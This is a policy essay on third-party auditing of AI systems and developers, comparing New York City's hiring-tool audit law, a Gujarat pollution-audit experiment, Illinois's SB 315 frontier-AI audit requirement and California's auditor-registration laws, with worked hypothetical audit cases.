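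Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants, so an auditor could follow the law exactly and still publish a reassuring ratio that means very little. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 0.375, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

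The city was slow to notice such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

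The department has since promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and see their tools demonstrated. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more active department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, a new research division, and algorithmic decisions among its priorities. These changes should help, because investigators who interview recruiters can find out how they use a score, which they can't learn from a website. But the city would still have to investigate employers one at a time to learn which ones the law covers.

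### Applying the two cases to frontier AI

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot | The employer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate and later with a bonus for accuracy | The employer |
| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | The city, for 32 companies in the first two years |
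| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The employer, which must publish a summary |
| What may follow a bad result | A fine or closure | A fine or closure | Nothing under this law, but possibly a discrimination claim |
| What may follow a missing audit | Closure and loss of utilities | Closure and loss of utilities | A fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day |

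Random assignment is easiest when there are many similar auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but a frontier developer might have only three or four qualified candidates. Even a random choice between two auditors would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with another contract, provided the developer could not reject the result at will. The developer would still need a narrow right to object, for example if the auditor also worked for a competitor.

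Rules on auditors' independence, such as those in Illinois's audit law, can forbid particular ties to clients but don't remove the pressure to please a client who is paying. Competition among licensed verifiers, an idea from California, could increase that pressure if developers may choose their own verifier. Gujarat's auditors were licensed and competed for clients, which led to audit reports that cost $200.

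Re-checking would be affordable but would require more specialists, who are scarce. If a second team repeated a fifth of the work in the illustrative AAL-2 audits of six developers, the repeated work would add 168 person-weeks a year to the original 840. The number of specialists needed would rise from about 38 to 46.

The more serious difficulty is that parts of an AI audit don't produce a repeatable measurement like a smoke reading. A second team can put the same questions about pathogens to a saved copy of the model and compare refusal rates. It cannot easily repeat an interview or measure whether managers took a warning seriously. Paying auditors for agreement with the second team could also discourage them from reporting an unusual problem the second team might miss. A bonus therefore seems suitable for repeatable tests but not for the audit as a whole.

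Publication of an audit should not depend on the company being audited. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post it on a public website. For frontier AI, the auditor could file the full report directly with a regulator, and a public register could list every developer the rules cover, the date of its last audit and the auditor's name. The public could then see when an audit was missing, even if most of each report stayed secret.

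Frontier developers are few and well known, so a whole company could not easily escape attention as an employer can in New York, but an individual model could. A developer that decides which of its internal models are covered could leave out the most dangerous one, and outsiders might not know it exists.

Penalties have to exceed what a company saves by avoiding the audit. If New York counted one violation per day, its maximum fine would be $547,500 a year, about the price of a single AAL-1 audit. A frontier developer could easily afford that, and might prefer it to an audit that could delay a launch. Even in Gujarat, where a factory that skipped its audit risked closure, about 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or were arguably exempt, but others chose to take the risk.

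### A common fund for AI assessments

The AI policy researchers Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 that frontier developers should pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie put at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. They compare this to the audit fees of a typical large listed company. An insurer could also choose and pay the assessors, but it would have its own interest in the result.

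If six developers each paid $10 million, the fund could buy 40 AAL-2 audits a year at about $1.5 million each, but those audits would need about 255 specialists, several times as many as are likely to be available. Much of the money might therefore be better spent on training auditors and building tests. The formula also needs revising, because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending and could pay much less than a rival that builds data centres.

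The small number of developers is a greater problem. If six developers contributed equally, the fund would get a sixth of its money from each, a larger share than other professions usually let an auditor get from one client. If contributions were voluntary, a developer unhappy with a report could threaten to stop paying, giving the fund much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor the developer paid directly. The developers also share an interest in undemanding audits, and a common fund could make it easier for them to pursue that interest together.

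The Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether a fund that developers pay into would work, because the researchers raised the money from sources other than the plants, so no plant could threaten to withdraw it. A compulsory levy would come closest to those conditions. Without a law, developers could pay several years' contributions in advance, with no right to a refund, which would make the threat to leave much weaker.

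A small number of auditors would also limit the fund. If only three organisations can do the work, each developer will meet the same people repeatedly, however fairly the fund assigns them. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, but Gujarat already rotated auditors under its old rules and still got false reports. And if the fund became the only buyer of frontier audits, an auditor who criticised its methods could not find another buyer for that work.

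Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring the founding companies together and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They hope this separation would also ease competition law concerns about rivals pooling resources. It would be safer to bar developers from voting on who audits whom, and to let them comment only on matters such as security and conflicts of interest. Government control would make a levy easier to collect but would expose the choice of auditors to political pressure.

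A fund can pay an auditor, but the developer still controls the auditor's access. Anthropic controlled the scope and redactions of METR's autumn review even though METR took no fee. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund's rules to guarantee sufficient access, protect assessors who report interference and penalise companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could enforce those rules only against companies that remain members, so the developer with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

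## Illinois: an annual audit required by law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, lets the company choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's old pollution rules did. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

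### Which companies need an audit, and when

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines by computing power and revenue. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later rounds of training count toward this total, but the computing a finished model uses to answer questions does not. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but does not need an audit.

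The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Brundage and colleagues proposed a much wider scope for audits. An Illinois auditor does not have to examine, for example, emotional dependence on chatbots or misuse that harms a few people at a time.

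The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, large developers must file a yearly statement of their owners and contacts, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's emergency management agency will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so the public will know which companies accept that the act covers them. Nobody could tell this under New York City's hiring law. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. By 1 January 2028, large developers must also have published a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

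Under the act, only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer over a missing audit, a missing document, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for each later one.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it would have paid for a thorough one. The developer would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

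### Independence, access and secrecy

An auditor counts as independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and its fee does not depend on the results. The auditor cannot own shares in its client, and the developer cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. But the act does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer or how many years in a row it may audit that developer, and it does not mention consulting work. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint investment programme like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify the auditor.

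The rules on who may audit were late additions. In May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from doing the audit (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The final text requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could therefore qualify, which fits Brundage's recommendation of mixed teams. Illinois does not license or approve auditors, whereas California has decided to set standards for them before requiring any audits.

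The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of any documents it has published under the act. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that could help a thief or an attacker, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to document the work well enough for anyone to repeat it. The clause does not mention interviews or direct use of the models. An auditor could argue that these are also necessary, but the act provides no procedure for settling the dispute.

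The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which sets rules for frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had concealed an incident from the state, unless the concealment also broke a promise in its framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the audit covers compliance with the whole act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as covering the framework requirements, which is closer to the text.

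The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommended improvements. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw.

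Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. These limits are stricter than those in METR's autumn review, where Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but "trade secrets" could still cover a great deal.

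The audit clause does not entitle even the state to the full report. If officials ask for access, the developer may redact their copy as it does the public one. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to hold one occasionally, perhaps through an investigation. The developer must keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five more years. Only the auditor and whoever receives the report at the company are certain to see the full text, and the act does not require the company to give it to the board.

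### One audit year

Suppose a developer called Larch had revenue of $800 million in 2027 and has trained a model above the computing threshold. On 1 January 2028, Larch publishes its safety framework, in which it promises to have an outside laboratory repeat its biological-weapons tests before every new model goes on sale.

In February, Larch asks three firms for bids. It hires an accounting firm that has worked with model-safety specialists before, for a fixed fee of $600,000. Larch does not need the state's permission. The act requires it to hire an auditor every year but sets no date for finishing the audit, so Larch could have waited until autumn. The act also does not specify what period the auditor should examine. This matters because an audit that covers a period is worth more than one that covers a single date, as with Type 2 and Type 1 SOC reports.

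The auditors arrive in July and work in a locked room at Larch's offices. They compare the dates of the laboratory's reports on four new models with the dates the models went on sale. The laboratory finished three of the reports before the models went on sale. The fourth model went on sale on 3 June, but the laboratory's report is dated 15 June. A manager explains that a competitor was about to launch.

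Larch has broken the law, because the act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The auditor has to decide whether the deviation is material, a word the act does not define. Selling a model before anyone outside had checked its biological tests is surely material. The auditor must therefore describe the lapse and the manager's explanation in the report, and should recommend a remedy, such as a release system that stays locked until the laboratory's report arrives. The auditor may still conclude that Larch substantially complied overall.

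Larch receives the report on 1 September, so it has until 1 October to publish the summary and the redacted copy. It removes the details of the biological tests and explains that they could help an attacker. Larch cannot lawfully remove the finding just because it is embarrassing. But if it interpreted the grounds for redaction too broadly, the auditor might be unable to object in public, since the act lets Larch impose confidentiality requirements. METR's current agreement with Anthropic is better because it lets METR comment on whether a redaction was justified.

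The act does not then require Larch to withdraw the model, adopt the recommendation or delay its next release. The Attorney General may seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the breach. If Larch had also told customers in July that it always followed its framework, that statement might be a second violation, though the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. That risk may give Larch a stronger reason to fix its release system than the penalty does.

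Larch also has an easier way to avoid the same finding in 2029, which is to change its promise to say that an outside laboratory "may" repeat the tests "where appropriate". It must publish the new wording with a justification within 30 days. If it then releases a model without consulting the laboratory, the next auditor will have no broken promise to report.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

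A second imaginary developer, Birch, writes a much worse framework and follows it exactly. Under this framework, a model counts as dangerous only if it could help someone kill 10,000 people. The only safeguard for such a model is a line in the terms of use that forbids making weapons. The head of sales approves each release after reading a one-page summary of the tests, and Birch "may consult outside experts".

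The auditor would probably report that Birch had substantially complied, with no material deviations, and Birch would face no penalty. Larch has far better safeguards but would get the worse report and may have to pay a penalty. The Illinois General Assembly required each framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as setting danger thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and protecting model weights. It did not specify how low a threshold must be or how well a safeguard must work, and it did not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The auditor's recommendations are also supposed to concern compliance.

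Three parts of the act give the auditor some influence over quality. A company would break the act if its framework left out one of the ten topics, however closely it followed the rest. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could criticise Birch for leaving safety decisions to the head of sales. The auditor also has to check compliance with the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the ban is in Section 10. If Birch announced that criminals could not use its model to make weapons, the auditor would need some evidence about whether that was true, and might have to test the model to get it.

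The act allows a developer to have weak safeguards as long as it is candid about them. Requiring candor at least makes it riskier to exaggerate. An auditor who has both the public and private versions of a risk report could also notice the kind of omission that METR found in Anthropic's August report.

### Is compliance the right place to start?

The best argument for beginning with compliance is that auditors can check it before detailed safety criteria exist, as Larch's auditors did. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar point, noting that safety benchmarks are still contested. If auditors had to judge whether safety measures were adequate without an agreed standard, two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, and developers would hire the more lenient one.

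Compliance audits also need fewer scarce specialists, perhaps as few as eight for six developers if each audit is as narrow as METR's autumn review. They would give audit firms experience and developers a reason to keep proper records. A later audit of adequacy would need both that experience and those records.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the bill reflected what lawmakers thought they could achieve. The law firm Akerman considers SB 315 important because it is "intentionally modest", and says it deals with risks that few people could argue should go unregulated.

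The main argument against compliance audits is that they discourage developers from making ambitious, specific commitments. It is almost impossible to show that a developer has broken a vague promise, so making precise ones carries more risk. The NYU center found that several developers' frameworks already contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Illinois adds a penalty for breaking a framework but none for writing a poor one, which gives lawyers a good reason to add more vague commitments.

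Outsiders may also misunderstand a clean report. Few of Birch's customers will read its framework, and a headline that Birch passed its state safety audit would reassure them without good reason. Iwry worries that, in the longer term, modest standards will get "locked in" and legislators will feel they have already dealt with the problem.

Starting with compliance seems right to me only if the state soon limits how vague a framework can be. 

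It could do this without settling the hardest scientific questions, by requiring every framework to state who decides on a release, which tests must come first and what result would stop the release. An auditor could check all three, and Birch would have to reveal that no result would stop a release. The NYU center suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and that other states go further by setting standards for the frameworks themselves.

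### California and New York

Unlike the Illinois law, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. The three laws are otherwise similar enough that a developer could probably use one framework for all of them. The Illinois auditor would then also be checking promises the developer had made to the other two states. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

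| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Every year | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
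| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before passing it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also included one, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which, according to the NYU center, the industry had heavy influence.

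### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill. Anthropic, the emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the non-profit Secure AI suggested amendments that clarified who may audit, what an audit should include and how developers may protect their secrets. One of the companies facing audits therefore helped to shape the rules for them. This may help explain why developers kept so much control over access and redaction, though it doesn't make the rules bad.

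A month earlier, the two companies had disagreed over another Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI later backed away from that position.

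OpenAI's support for SB 315 is part of a plan to get states to pass matching laws until Congress adopts a national one. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), lists independent audits among the essential elements, but warns states against "policy creep" and wants federal experts to do the highly technical reviews. OpenAI would therefore probably resist if Illinois tried to extend its audits from checking compliance to judging adequacy.

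Trade groups opposed the audit clause. NetChoice (2026) told legislators that they were demanding the impossible, because frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. This is largely true, but it is a stronger argument against auditing whether a developer's safety commitments are adequate than against auditing whether the developer kept them. An auditor can check whether Larch kept its promise about the laboratory without new scientific methods. NetChoice also objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, which is not in the final act.

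A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold can afford an audit. At the estimated price, an AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1% of its revenue. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the cost. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, replies that $500 million will seem a less impressive sum as the industry grows, which is a reason to review the threshold from time to time.

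### The federal threat and the wait for 2028

President Trump has ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, and the federal government joined the case. Proskauer (2026) believed this was the first such intervention since the order. Colorado later repealed the law, according to Akerman.

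Wilson Sonsini (2026) wrote in July that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but that the audit requirement might leave Illinois more exposed to a challenge. No lawsuit against SB 315 had become public by early December. Congress could also override the law. A draft House bill in June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

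The Illinois act lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the emergency management agency recognises it as equivalent. The federal standard must require independent audits, and those audits must cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit clause leaves out. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate the Illinois act.

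Law firms are already telling developers to prepare. Latham & Watkins advises them to look for auditors now, because few are qualified, and to consider firms that do cybersecurity or SOC 2 work and could learn about frontier models in time. Levi and colleagues recommend a trial audit before 2028, so that a developer can find its faults before it has to publish them.

The audit firms' progress is harder to judge. The AICPA's revised SOC 2 criteria would take effect the day before the Illinois audits begin. They could help an accountant assess a developer's internal controls, but they don't cover how to audit a framework for catastrophic risk. The six companies that promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 could give firms their first real practice, a year before Illinois requires audits.

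## California: setting standards for auditors before requiring audits

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will not approve the auditors. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that set rules for AI auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

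California's legislators first tried to require audits, but SB 53 lost its audit clause, as did bills on healthcare software and companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes these failures mainly to the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards, and how auditors stay independent. Its evidence is a letter in which trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1405 to address that lack of rules, so this explanation supports her own bill. The Chamber and TechNet also objected to SB 813, which was meant to supply some of the missing standards. They preferred established national and international standards, which is consistent with their letter, but a developer that wanted no audits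 at all could make the same argument.

### What the state will ask of an IVO

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency, which houses the state's technology department, to set rules by 1 January 2028 for auditors that want to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). The rules must cover how an auditor applies, what it has to show and how it can lose IVO status.

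An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess a system's risks and explain the measurements behind its assessment, whether it has enough technical experts, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The two attacks on METR in 2026 are a reason to include cybersecurity.

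Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any change in its governance or funding that affects its independence. It does not have to report what it found at individual companies.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what a competent audit would involve, but including them gives the companies a say in who is qualified to audit them.

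### The register of auditors

AB 1405 has more force. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework, but probably not testing whether a new model can help make biological weapons, unless the test is part of a compliance audit. METR could therefore continue most of its present work without registering.

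Registration is easy. An auditor submits its name, its certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number.

The demanding rules apply to the audits themselves. An audit team must collectively have the skills the audit needs, which is consistent with the argument for mixed teams. The team must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few such standards exist in frontier safety, so this rule requires little there.

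The auditor's report must suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate and disclose any material gaps in evidence or access. If a developer cancelled part of an audit midway, as Anthropic did during METR's autumn review, the auditor would have to record what it could not assess. But the auditor gives this report to the audited company, and neither California law requires anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Illinois, by contrast, requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings.

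An auditor that breaks the rules may lose its registration, which it needs to perform covered audits, but it first gets a chance to contest the decision or correct the fault. The agency may also refer the case to the Attorney General.

### The effect on a small pool of auditors

California's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot evaluate its own work, and nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the audited company. Anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at that company must wait 12 months before auditing it. If the law had applied in 2026, Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR that summer, would have had to wait a year before joining a covered audit of his old work. Brundage suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, but the rule would prohibit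 this for tasks that concerned their former duties.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such rule, so auditors can apply for a job there as soon as they sign the report. This is a serious omission, because the hope of such a job can make an auditor lenient.

Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This spares them from following two sets of rules, but it favours accounting firms over the specialist evaluators who know frontier models best.

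The cost of registering could also favour large firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If registration fees covered this cost and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. With 524 registrants, the number of companies in Britain's AI assurance market, each would pay about $9,500 to $19,000. The final scheme may cost less, but a flat fee would still burden a small non-profit more than an accounting firm.

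Neither law provides training for auditors, but the laws may increase supply by making clear what expertise firms should invest in and by giving new firms a credential that cautious developers can recognise. Designation as an IVO would also be good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so developers will probably choose their first Illinois auditors before any IVO exists.

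### The legal shield that disappeared

SB 813 originally gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. The March 2025 version, *California Senate Bill SB813* (California Legislature, 2025), would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

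The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that puts a certified driving system into its fleet, notices serious safety problems, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill's liability shield, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The shield would also give companies a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could help to prove intent. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and believed that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

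The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken its legal protection for certified developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) states that by May 2025 a certificate created only a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. In January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no legal protection among the bill's provisions. TechNet complained that the scheme now "lacks clear incentives".

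Under the final law, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant in a lawsuit over harm, but does not decide the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California had wanted. They argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, without a legal shield for companies.

Weakening the legal protection for audited developers removed much of their incentive to buy an audit. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that leads to a $1 billion claim, and a 50 per cent chance of losing the case. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. The complete defence would remove nearly all of that. If the presumption cut the chance of losing to 30 per cent, it would save the developer $2 million a year. If allowing the audit only as evidence cut the chance to 45 per cent, it would save $500,000.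 An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so only the complete defence and the presumption would save enough to pay for it.

The complete defence would also have removed the developer's $5 million incentive to prevent the accident. Certification would have had to make models much safer to make up for that, and in 2025 no certifier had shown that it could. Dropping the defence was probably right, even though it left developers with little to gain from the law.

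### Why would a developer volunteer?

Fathom's chief executive argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that an IVO gives a company "a credible way to show their system safeguards work". This argument may persuade a small developer unknown to large customers. A leading developer has less to gain, because its customers can't easily go elsewhere.

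The evidence clause might appeal to a developer that expects lawsuits. But telling a jury about an audit gives the victim's lawyer a reason to ask for the report. The clause is also unclear about which audits qualify. Earlier drafts required the state to write safety standards for AI systems, but legislators removed this requirement on 24 August, along with a proposed state commission, according to a letter from the software trade association BSA. The agency must still identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for auditors. A court may have to decide whether that is enough for an audit to qualify.

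Developers may also volunteer for audits now to prepare for compulsory ones later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicted to MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". A developer that expects compulsory audits could use a voluntary one to find its weaknesses privately and help shape the methods that later become compulsory. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement. Because the scheme is voluntary, this support does not commit OpenAI to being audited.

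The first steady demand for registered auditors may come from another law. On 10 September, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot companies to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Because these audits check compliance with state law, the companies would probably have to use registered auditors from 2029. The work would give audit firms income and experience, though in child safety rather than in biological weapons or stolen model weights.

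### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who call it "regulatory markets". The government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one but may choose which. For example, the government might set a limit on how often skilled attackers can get useful weapons advice from a model. One private regulator might monitor conversations continuously, while another might send in a new team of attackers every month. The government would accept either method if it kept developers within the limit.

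Supporters of this arrangement argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that detailed rules soon become outdated. Private regulators could hire experts more easily and would have to improve their methods to win business. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea from Hadfield to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who proposed a version called "private governance", and then to Fathom, which turned Ball's version into model legislation.

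| | Regulatory market | SB 813 in March 2025 | The laws as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No, but certified models get a legal defence | No |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government sets the outcomes | The certifier, under a plan the Attorney General accepts | Nobody, beyond existing state law |
| Who chooses and pays the verifier? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
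| What follows a bad finding? | No certificate | No certificate, and no legal defence | Nothing under these two laws |
| How can a verifier lose its status? | By failing to deliver the outcomes | Several ways, including a certified model causing significant harm | Through misconduct, conflicts or poor work |

California has therefore adopted the theory's licensing system, but not its outcome requirements or mandatory participation. A draft from the summer of 2026 came closer to the theory, because its commission would have written an "advanced safety standard" based partly on demonstrable results. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to write standards for every industry. The criticism was fair, but the final law does not assign those standards to anyone else.

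### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

A developer that chooses its own verifier can pick a less demanding one. Verifiers may then compete by making certificates easier to get rather than by improving their methods, which the Senate Judiciary Committee called a "race to the bottom". This happened among pollution auditors in Gujarat, who competed for factories' business. LawAI considers this a basic flaw in IVO schemes and would instead require developers to carry liability insurance.

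Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that Gujarat's regulator rarely checked the auditors' results. A government that measures outcomes will see that a lenient verifier's clients cause more harm, and will revoke the verifier's licence. A verifier that expected this would not lower its standards, however much a client offered.

The reply works for common harms, but catastrophes are too rare. If one verifier's clients leak customers' data ten times as often as another's, a regulator could notice within months. But suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 1 per cent chance. If each verifier has three clients, there is still an 86 per cent chance that none of the lenient verifier's clients will cause a catastrophe in five years. The regulator would have to watch them for about a century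 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. By then the victims would already have been harmed, and the worst penalty the licensing scheme could impose on the verifier would be the loss of its business.

Near misses would provide evidence sooner than catastrophes. If they were a hundred times as common, the lenient verifier's three clients would together have about three a year, while the strict verifier's clients would have about one every three years. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a verifier that let its clients hide incidents would appear safer than the others.

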